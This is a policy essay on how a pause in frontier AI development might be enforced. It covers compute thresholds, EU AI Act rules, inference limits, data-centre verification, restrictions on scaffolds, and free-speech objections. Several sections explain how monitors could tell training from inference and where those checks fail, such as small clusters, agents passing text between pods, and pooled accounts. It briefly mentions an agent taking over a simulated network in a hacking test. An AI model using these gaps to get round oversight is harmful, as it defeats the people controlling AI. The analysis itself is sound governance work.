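A lower threshold also affects many more developers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same rate, 1,600 chips would reach it in about a week, while reaching 10^26 in a week would require 160,000. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 would therefore extend it from a handful of companies to many start-ups and perhaps some universities. The MIRI draft would let its technical body approve larger runs for uses such as medical technology, which would help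 developers of specialised models but not a small company that wants to train a general chatbot.

In return, the rule stays simple. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, nobody has to watch how people use models, and the regulator can change one number if a much better scaffold appears.

But the margin does not cover models that already exist. If a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the pause, and augmentation is equivalent to 10 times more training compute, the augmented model performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times the level the regulator wanted to stay below. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using the ones with published weights, so their draft only limits further training of them. A supporter of the margin can reply that people at least have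 some experience with the old models, but that experience does not extend to future scaffolds.

### What existing laws count

No country has a pause in force, but the European Union's AI Act sets a training-compute threshold, and the rules for applying it show how a law can treat changes made after pre-training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The model's provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

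The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts. A provider that expects to cross the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission. One that expects to stay below it must keep tracking compute throughout the model's life, so a long series of fine-tuning runs could bring the model under the stricter rules.

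The total includes some inference. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, it covers computation used to generate synthetic training data as well as pre-training and fine-tuning. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, had suggested counting all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. If a company uses its model to write a million programs, that computation counts when the company trains on the programs but not when it sells them to customers.

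This closes part of the gap that distillation would leave in a pause, but does not cover ordinary use. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that computation at the time of use weakens the link between training compute and capability. They recommend using the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

Augmentation can still matter in two cases. The provider of a model above the threshold may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, and the European Commission advises the provider to include information such as the tools it expects the model to use. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact under a separate list of criteria. This lets it cover models that perform unusually well for their training compute, but it must justify each designation individually.

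The rules for people who modify someone else's model are much looser. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a modifier takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For gpt-oss-120b, a third is about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 17 times the MIRI draft's limit on post-training. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives a fixed figure of a third of 10^25 FLOP for the most advanced models. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says that such fixed figures apply only when the modifier can't know or estimate the original model's training compute.

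The law firm also describes the one-third test as an indication of what really matters, a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or risk. A scaffold could cause such a change, but it uses no training compute, so it cannot meet the test. Its builder may instead have to follow the Act's separate rules for AI systems. A pause that counted compute the European way would therefore cover a developer that kept training an old model, but not one that kept improving the software around it.

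### Combining training and inference in one rule

Adding inference to the training total does not give a useful measure of how dangerous a model is. A model that uses a trillion weights per token needs about 2 × 10^16 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens. Even if a user uses 10,000 times as much computation on one task, that adds only 0.002% to a training total of 10^25 FLOP. Adding up all the inference over a model's life would measure its popularity instead. If a billion people each received 1,000 tokens a day from this model, its inference would reach 10^25 FLOP in five days.

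A combined rule has to compare orders of magnitude instead. Ord offered the exchange rate of 0.7 in the Forethought essay as a rough guide to capability, but a regulator could turn it into a rule. Suppose effective compute must stay below 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how many times the normal inference budget an operator could use on a task at the middle rate of 0.7 and at the ends of the range, 0.5 and 1.

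| Training compute | If each order of magnitude counts as 0.5 | If it counts as 0.7 | If it counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 100 times | 27 times | 10 times |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 times | 720 times | 100 times |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1,000,000 times | 19,000 times | 1,000 times |

A sliding allowance is fairer than a lower threshold because it restricts only the people who use large budgets. It would also apply to models from before the pause. But the allowance for a 10^24 FLOP model changes by a factor of 100 depending on which figure the regulator uses, and the true figure differs between tasks. The regulator would also have to define a normal budget, although models already vary widely in how long they reason by default. Someone would also have to measure each user's inference compute, because the rule would depend on it.

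Ord preferred a version that avoids this last difficulty. It has two training thresholds, one at 10^26 FLOP for all models and one at perhaps 10^24 for models trained to benefit from heavy inference. Because the lower threshold depends on how the developer trained the model, not on how much inference anyone later uses, a regulator could apply it before release without regulating users. Ord acknowledged that this makes the rule more complicated and gives it fewer bright lines.

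In early 2025, this distinction separated a few reasoning models from the rest. Developers now routinely train leading models to reason, so only the lower threshold would matter for most of them, and the rule would work much like a single threshold at 10^24.

A developer could also release a model without reasoning training and leave that step to others. The step can take little compute; the run that taught a small Qwen model to combine its own solutions used less than 10^21 FLOP. A regulator could respond by covering any model above 10^24 FLOP that somebody could easily train to reason, but it would again have to decide what "easily" means. The two-threshold rule is still useful in one case. A developer that wants to train a large specialised model, such as one for weather forecasting, could use the higher threshold by showing that the model has no capacity for extended reasoning.

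### Telling inference from training

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) points out that agreements that restrict training but allow inference need a way to tell the two apart on monitored chips. Even a training-only pause therefore requires some monitoring of inference. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could visit data centres, watch through tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. If they couldn't establish what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

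Network speed is one of the more practical ways to tell training from inference. Chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips running separate copies of a finished model exchange very little. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes dividing a data centre into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and slow ones between pods. The operator could use every pod for inference but couldn't combine them for a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see the operator's code.

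Power draw also helps identify what a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used it to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work on a single chip with 97% accuracy. If the errors were spread evenly, one reading of 10,000 chips that were all running inference would misclassify about 300. That might be tolerable, because a large training run would make thousands of connected chips look like training at once, and inspectors could disregard scattered errors.

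*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary" as inference grows more powerful and the two kinds of work become more alike. Reinforcement learning already consists largely of inference, and a model that learned continually would keep training while it ran inference.

A bigger problem for a pause that covers augmentation is that recognising inference doesn't reveal what it is for. Slow connections between pods would barely hinder a large team of agents, because agents communicate in text. OpenAI's agents wrote 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. That is roughly 500 gigabytes, which an ordinary home internet connection could carry in the same time.

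Monitoring would also have to cover smaller clusters. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s because they would need about two years to reach its limit on training. Running a model takes far less computation. Even at a tenth of their nominal speed, 16 H100s running gpt-oss-120b could write 130 billion tokens in about ten days, not counting the computation needed to read them. The tokens would be worth much less than those from OpenAI's unreleased model, but a limit on the amount of inference would miss them completely if clusters this small stayed unmonitored.

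Scher and colleagues say that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence. In August 2025 they thought this mattered little, because existing models didn't seem capable enough to advance that research much. The recent acceleration at Anthropic makes that view harder to defend.

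### What providers already record

Companies that sell access to models know much more about inference than an inspector could learn from a power meter. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon offer. All four count the tokens in each request, including reasoning tokens that the user may never see. They identify the account behind a request and can usually tell which region handled it. The three providers it studies most closely also cap how fast each account can use a model. None of the four reports how much energy a request uses.

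A regulator could use these records to limit tokens per account or per day fairly soon. Limiting computation per task would be harder, because the provider sees only individual requests. An agent may send thousands of requests for one task, and a business may send thousands for unrelated customers. The scaffold usually tracks which requests belong together, so a law could require it to label them, but the provider would have to trust the labels. A company that only rents out chips knows even less. It can record who rented them, for how long and how heavily they were used, but not necessarily which model they ran.

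Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling inference. Fifteen have commercial components in use at a major provider. The other five include cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced an answer, which still need basic research. A high rating means only that the commercial components exist, not that an outsider could rely on them to enforce a law.

A second, independent rater scored 7 of the 20 mechanisms, agreed exactly on 5, and was one step more cautious on the other 2. Using the second rater's scores for those 2 would reduce the count from 15 to 13. A common measure of agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. Seven items are too few for either figure to show much more than broad agreement.

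More important for a pause, Ansari judged none of the 20 mechanisms adequate against an operator with a state's resources. They mostly assume that the company running the model cooperates. They could therefore support a domestic law with audits and fines, but the United States and China couldn't rely on each other's billing records, which is presumably why the MIRI draft puts inspectors in the buildings. The ratings also come from large commercial providers and don't extend to people who run open-weight models themselves.

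Goemans and colleagues consider whether cloud companies could watch for unusual patterns instead of applying a fixed limit. A sudden jump in inference might justify a closer look if an automatic filter had also detected dangerous content and the customer had no known legitimate reason for it. But they doubt that misuse will always require enough inference to stand out. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test supports that doubt. GPT-6.2 Astra typically used about 73 million tokens to take over the simulated network, which is as many as a software company would use in a day if it ran 73 coding agents at a million tokens each. Inference that worries nobody can also stand out, as the Navier–Stokes run would have.

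### Splitting and sharing the work

Lawmakers who limit inference also have to decide whose use to count together. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, and the law allows each user 100 attempts. One user has about a 10% chance of success. If fifty people each make 100 attempts and share their results, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%, and none of them has exceeded the limit.

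Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, argues that no total of inference computation is really meaningful, for reasons like these. Several groups may run the same agent on the same problem, unaware of each other. An agent may save results that a different agent uses a year later, which makes it unclear where one run ends and the next begins. After distillation, a model can repeat a successful result with hardly any inference. The same number of FLOP also achieves very different things in different models, especially those designed for efficient inference.

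This objection is strong against treating a total as a measure of capability, but weaker against using a limit as a practical obstacle. People also split their income to stay under tax thresholds, and governments respond with rules for connected persons. A provider could similarly combine accounts that share an owner, a payment card or a scaffold. People who want to pool inference for a crime would have to find and trust each other. But a limit would still miss the computation behind stored results, because no provider can tell how much went into a document that a user pastes into a prompt.

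### Counting steps without a human

Osogami proposes regulating how long an agent acts on its own. After T actions in a row, the agent would have to stop or continue under careful human supervision. Regulators would raise T gradually, allowing slightly longer sequences once there was good evidence that sequences of a given length carried very low risk. Osogami compares this to the reasoning behind compute thresholds, where safe experience with models at 10^24 FLOP gives some confidence about models at 10^25.

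The count would need to include only actions with effects outside the agent, such as calling a tool or contacting a person, and not writing a token or thinking through a plan. Before deployment, the developer would give the regulator a list of permitted actions, the proposed limit and evidence that action sequences shorter than the limit are safe. The agent would keep its own count and shut down when it reached the limit. Agents working together would share one count, though Osogami has no solution for agents that help each other by chance.

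For the treasurer's agent, T might be 20. The agent could open the membership file, run and correct its program, and draft the reminders without interruption, then ask her before sending anything, which seems a sensible place to stop. This limit also partly avoids the problem of stored results, because an agent still has to act on a plan however much computation went into making it.

But the count depends heavily on what qualifies as one action. Sending 400 emails could be 400 actions, or one if the agent has a tool that sends them all. Running code makes counting harder, since one action can start a program that does thousands of things. Osogami answers that an agent is unfit for deployment if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each one is safe. That standard would rule out most of today's coding agents, which can write and run any program.

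The evidence would also build up slowly. If a regulator needed a month to approve each additional step, an agent would reach 1,000 steps after about 83 years. Regulators would more likely raise the limit by a percentage or double it, but they would then allow sequences much longer than any they had tested. Osogami accepts that the proposal would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intended.

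A limit on steps would also leave a lot of augmentation outside a pause. A model that generates ten million tokens of reasoning, or picks the most common of thousands of its own answers, may take no outside action until it replies. If the worry is that someone will get the design of a weapon, the harm comes from that reply. A step limit is better suited to the risk that an agent will do damage before anyone notices, which is closer to what happened in the 2026 test incidents. It could work alongside a training threshold, and Osogami presents it as one part of a wider set of rules.

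### Privacy and the cost to ordinary users

A regulator can monitor a training run without learning anything about the public, but monitoring individual requests could reveal what people ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Ansari notes that such monitoring directly affects users' privacy, and that the law on this is much less developed than the technology.

How much a limit intrudes on users' privacy depends on what it measures. Token counts reveal fairly little, and providers already need them for billing. Enforcing a limit across several providers would require them to share the counts, which would create a central record of how much each person uses AI. Inspecting content is far more intrusive. If a provider handled a billion requests a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in 100,000, that would be 10,000 false alarms a day. Goemans and colleagues suggest reducing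 the intrusion with an automatic system that keeps logs only when a precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse.

Most people would hardly notice a limit of 10 million tokens per task, because nearly all everyday questions would stay under it. Even the medical answers in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues levelled off far below that. The limit would affect programmers, mathematicians and scientists, whose work gains most from long reasoning, and security staff looking for flaws before criminals find them. Exempting them would require an approval process, which large companies could handle more easily than individuals. Everybody might also pay a little more, since monitoring takes computation, though counting tokens would cost far less than the monitoring OpenAI introduced in its research clusters.

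Fairness is one argument for limiting computation at inference. Ord observed that heavy inference lets richer users buy better answers, where previously almost everyone got the same quality for about a dollar a day. A limit would narrow that difference, at least among customers of the large providers.

A limit on inference would do much less about people who run open-weight models on their own hardware. Enforcing it there would mean monitoring consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues say would be morally undesirable even if it worked. The limit would therefore be strictest for identifiable customers of commercial services, whose providers can already refuse dangerous requests and close accounts.

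## Restricting scaffolds and research on them

If a government can't see what people run on their own computers, it could try to restrict scaffolds instead. A law might forbid publishing scaffold code, selling agents, running agents with certain tools, or researching better scaffolds. The table applies each rule to a hobbyist who has written a 300-line loop around gpt-oss-20b, a company that sells a coding agent, and an AI laboratory whose agents run experiments for its own researchers.

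| Rule | Hobbyist's loop | Commercial coding agent | Laboratory's research agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No publishing scaffold code | The hobbyist can use it but not share it | Little effect if the code stays on the company's servers | No effect |
| No selling agents | No effect if it is free | Ends the product | No effect, since the laboratory uses them itself |
| No running agents with certain tools | Applies, but inspectors would almost never find out | Applies, and inspectors could check | Applies, and inspectors could check |
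| No research on better scaffolds | Applies to almost any improvement | Freezes the product | Stops work on the agents |

A ban on publishing would burden hobbyists but have little effect on laboratories, whose agents are far more capable and do much more to speed up AI research. A ban on sales has a similar flaw, because laboratories could still use agents that nobody else could buy.

A rule restricting agents' tools would apply inside the laboratory, but its effect would depend on which tools it listed. An agent that can run code can write most other tools for itself, so the rule would achieve little unless it banned code execution, which would put an end to coding agents. A legislature could instead let agents run code in a sealed environment but require approval before they access the live internet or start a training run. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its own clusters in 2026.

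Research is the hardest of the four to define. If the treasurer saves a note that her club writes dates day-first, and her agent then makes fewer mistakes, she has improved a scaffold. A workable rule would have to ignore changes like this and target general methods such as recursive self-aggregation.

### What the MIRI draft would restrict

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has the most detailed research restrictions so far. Article VIII covers research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the agreement harder to verify. Its four examples are better ways to train general-purpose models, training methods that avoid monitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. Research on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, stays legal if it doesn't advance general abilities.

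An international technical body would classify restricted research as "controlled" or "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and prevent banned research. They would also have to stop people from funding, hosting, teaching or publishing banned research.

The draft is ambiguous about scaffolds. None of the four examples mentions them, and the definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes methods that don't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. But the list of examples is not exhaustive, and according to the commentary on Article VIII, the ban should cover all research that might increase AI capabilities, including advances in inference algorithms.

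Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress in one step. They think an invention that made much better use of inference could threaten the agreement with little warning.

Read most naturally, the draft would restrict research on a powerful general method of inference, but not on a scaffold that does a club's accounts. A coding agent is harder to classify because it has only one application, but that application is a large part of AI research. People could keep running and selling existing scaffolds. If MIRI wants the ban to cover inference methods, it should name them in the article itself, where a government would look first.

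The technical body could also change the definition of restricted research later. In an emergency, its head could change the definition immediately. That change would last thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to approve it.

The commentary on Article XIII adds that the body should watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. But the article provides for tests only of models that developers train or post-train under the agreement. It seems to leave out pre-agreement models that nobody has trained further, which are the models people would be building new scaffolds for.

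### Checking compliance

Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers, punished violations and took reports of accidental discoveries. The United States and China would interview researchers, track where people with relevant experience worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Inspectors could demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country.

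These checks depend on few people being able to do the research. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But anyone who can program can build a scaffold, and the same source gives a figure of 47 million professional software developers.

Scher, the draft's lead author, later catalogued 28 possible checks in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), without deciding which research a government should ban. He rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as the best ways to find secret projects. For known organisations, he prefers automated review of their code and their models' written output.

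He also values checking training runs for unfamiliar methods. Someone who developed a new training method in secret would probably need a large, monitored cluster to get much out of it, and inspectors could catch it there. This check wouldn't work for scaffolds, because their inventors can use them without training anything.

Scaffold research would also use too little computation to attract attention. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading open-weight models took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP, and he knows of no reliable way to find clusters that small. Suppose our hobbyist moves up to gpt-oss-120b and tests a new scaffold on 87 tasks, three times each, using a million tokens per attempt. That takes about 2.7 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly seven hours on one H100 at a tenth of its nominal speed. The hobbyist could test more than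 350 scaffolds before using 10^21 FLOP.

A ban could still deter people nobody is watching. Scher guesses that making frontier AI research illegal would cut effort on it to 1–10% of the previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. I expect a smaller effect on scaffold work, if only because many people who improve scaffolds don't think of themselves as AI researchers.

Scher warns that without safeguards, governments could use the checks for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. That risk grows with the number of people under observation, which is an argument against extending the checks from a few thousand specialists to programmers in general.

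### Software that nobody can embargo

Scaffolds and skill files are short pieces of text, and no satellite or power meter can detect them. A pause on training or on data centres therefore leaves people free to improve everything they put around a model.

Some of these improvements happen outside the scaffold. Suppose the treasurer's bank lets programs look up payments directly, so her agent no longer has to search a web page. The agent now finishes more of its work, though neither the model nor the scaffold has changed. Better test suites and proof checkers, originally built for human users, have a similar effect. A ban on scaffold research could hardly cover banks and software testers.

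This may matter less than it seems. The largest gains from prompts and scaffolds may come early, so the remaining improvement might be two- or threefold, not tenfold. Developers also need to run inference to compare versions, so a shortage of chips would slow them somewhat, especially if they work with large teams of agents. Such teams are often chaotic in practice, and if they need smarter models to work well, a pause on training would hold them back even without a rule about scaffolds.

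### Free expression

American law would make some of these bans hard to defend. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably covers training and inference algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably doesn't cover weights, which are instructions to a machine. By this reasoning, a published scaffold has a good claim to protection. A skill file has a better one, since a ban on publishing it would look much like a ban on publishing a manual.

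Rules against publishing AI research would face a particularly strict test. Courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional unless the government shows that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark and Scher describe a rare government success in 1979, when a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. A scaffold that makes a model somewhat better at programming is much less obviously dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.

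A newer case concerns code for 3D-printing guns. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) explains that New Jersey made it a crime to give this code to anyone who isn't a licensed gun manufacturer. The company Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in a federal appeals court in February 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that code can be protected speech but found that the company hadn't presented enough facts to show that its own code was expressive.

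In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates something must also be expressive in some other way to qualify for First Amendment coverage. If the appeals court's approach stands, a programmer who publishes a scaffold to explain a technique would probably have a stronger case than a company that distributes one purely as a product.

Rules about selling or running agents are easier to defend in court than limits on publication, because they mainly regulate what people do with software. Mark and Scher note that courts have often upheld rules on source code when the rules didn't target its message. A legislature that wants to restrict scaffolds would therefore do better to start with products and dangerous uses than with publication.

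### What safety testers would lose

Safety testers need good scaffolds too, so a ban on scaffold research would have to exempt their work. The MIRI draft could do this by classifying that work as controlled research. But a few licensed laboratories would probably find fewer good scaffolds than thousands of programmers do now.

A publication ban would also make new scaffolds harder to notice. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers watch code-sharing sites, social media and agent leaderboards, and retest released models when somebody finds a better technique. If sharing became illegal, some people would still share techniques privately, and developers would learn of them later, perhaps only after someone had misused them.

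### Duties for firms instead of bans for everyone

None of this rules out obligations on large companies. The discussion draft described in *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, from Rep. Trahan's office, would put its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. They would have to hire a licensed independent auditor and publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks that covers their own use of models as well as public releases. Fines could reach $1 million a day.

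Such a law would cover the laboratory's research agents but not the hobbyist. It would probably not cover a company that sells a coding agent but trains no models, however capable the agent is. A legislature could fill that gap with a separate test for products.

Goemans and colleagues propose a broader set of rules along these lines. They want to keep rules for models and add rules for systems, organisations, agents and cloud services, but they don't call for a pause or a ban on scaffolds. They work either at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells models and agents, or at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

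The rules for systems would apply only to unusually capable ones, so they would cover the commercial coding agent if it is capable enough. Most makers of language-learning apps or customer-service bots would have no new duties.

Rules for organisations would cover the laboratory, even if it never sold its agents. It might have to do an extra review before giving a model much more time to reason, or before using a scaffold that had unlocked an unexpected ability. Stricter versions would require companies to register or get authorised. Goemans and colleagues concede that this could favour established firms, become a paperwork exercise, and do little about open-weight models.

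Rules for agents would limit what an agent can access, give it an identity so that others can trace its actions, and set standards for how agents communicate. Developers would also test agents in groups, since agents may collude or interfere with each other even when each behaves well alone. For cloud services, Goemans and colleagues discuss checking customers' identities and monitoring inference, but note objections that identity checks would conflict with privacy rules.

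The last part of their proposal, societal resilience, assumes that some misuse will get through. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers and the sequences they request. This could stop someone from making a dangerous virus whether the instructions came from a closed model, a hobbyist's agent or a textbook. Resilience is the only part of the proposal that helps much against a person running open weights at home, because it doesn't require finding that person first.

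Critics could say that so many layers would overstretch regulators. Goemans and colleagues answer that governments should prepare the layers before rules for models fail, but admit that some may prove unworkable. Scher and colleagues, who support a long pause, object more fundamentally that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may be cheap to attack with but infeasible to defend against, and that other defences may arrive too late. Although resilience protects well against many kinds of misuse, it is a poor defence against a superintelligence that people can't control.

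### Limiting new open weights

A government could also leave scaffolds alone and restrict the models that people can put in them. If nobody could release new open weights above some level of capability, public scaffolds would have to run on ageing open models or on closed ones that their providers control.

How much a release limit would add depends on the pause. Under the American bill, it would matter mainly for new models below the threshold, such as one similar to gpt-oss-120b, because companies could still train and publish them.

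Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing models could survive a First Amendment challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, agrees that weights are not protected speech. Another, more cautious Lawfare article warns that courts may strike down American laws if lawmakers ignore exactly which part of an AI system they are regulating.

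The digital-rights group EFF objects to restricting access to models at all. It was responding to the Trump administration's export controls on two of Anthropic's closed models, but its argument applies at least as strongly to open ones. It argues that people need these tools to exercise free expression, and that defenders need them to find security flaws before attackers do. A release limit would also make independent researchers more dependent on the few companies that control closed models.

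If only American companies had to stop, developers in other countries could undo much of the benefit. Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models, so an American hobbyist could download the next Chinese model and run the same scaffold around it.

### Costs at home without limits abroad

Opponents of any pause apply that point to the whole policy. Sam Raus argues in Townhall, a conservative outlet, that a domestic ban would constrain the United States while companies such as DeepSeek kept improving their models. He would enforce existing laws against hacking, fraud and theft, and add narrow rules where those laws fall short, rather than limit AI's capabilities.

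One advantage of enforcing existing laws is that they apply whether an ability came from training, inference or a scaffold. But prosecutors usually act after the damage is done, which is a serious drawback if the damage is a catastrophe. It is also hard to prosecute someone in a country that won't cooperate.

The argument about foreign rivals is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that an American pause without China might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Even a pause by both countries might gain only a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless the two governments enforced it worldwide.

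Widening the pause to scaffolds makes this problem worse. The United States can slow training abroad by restricting chip exports, but it has no comparable way to slow scaffold development there. An American ban would stop law-abiding companies from improving their products, while foreign competitors would copy existing scaffolds and write better ones.

Supporters answer that they don't intend to limit the restrictions to the United States. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements. But an instruction to negotiate doesn't bind China, and the domestic restrictions could take effect long before any agreement.

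A leader's advantage may also last longer than opponents fear. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As the gap closes, the follower has less to learn and slows down. This supports a training pause more than a ban on scaffolds, although it gives supporters one argument against publishing new scaffolds, because a rival could combine them with its own newer models.

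The same model suggests that a broad agreement would be harder to sustain. In Gan's account, two countries can keep cooperating only while the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either gains from cooperation. As computing power grows, a secret project could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation holds until month 18.9, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. Covering scaffolds would raise that cost, because inspectors would have to look for small pieces of software as well as large clusters of chips. Unless scaffolds alone could give a cheating country a dangerous lead, including them could shorten the agreement without making it much safer.
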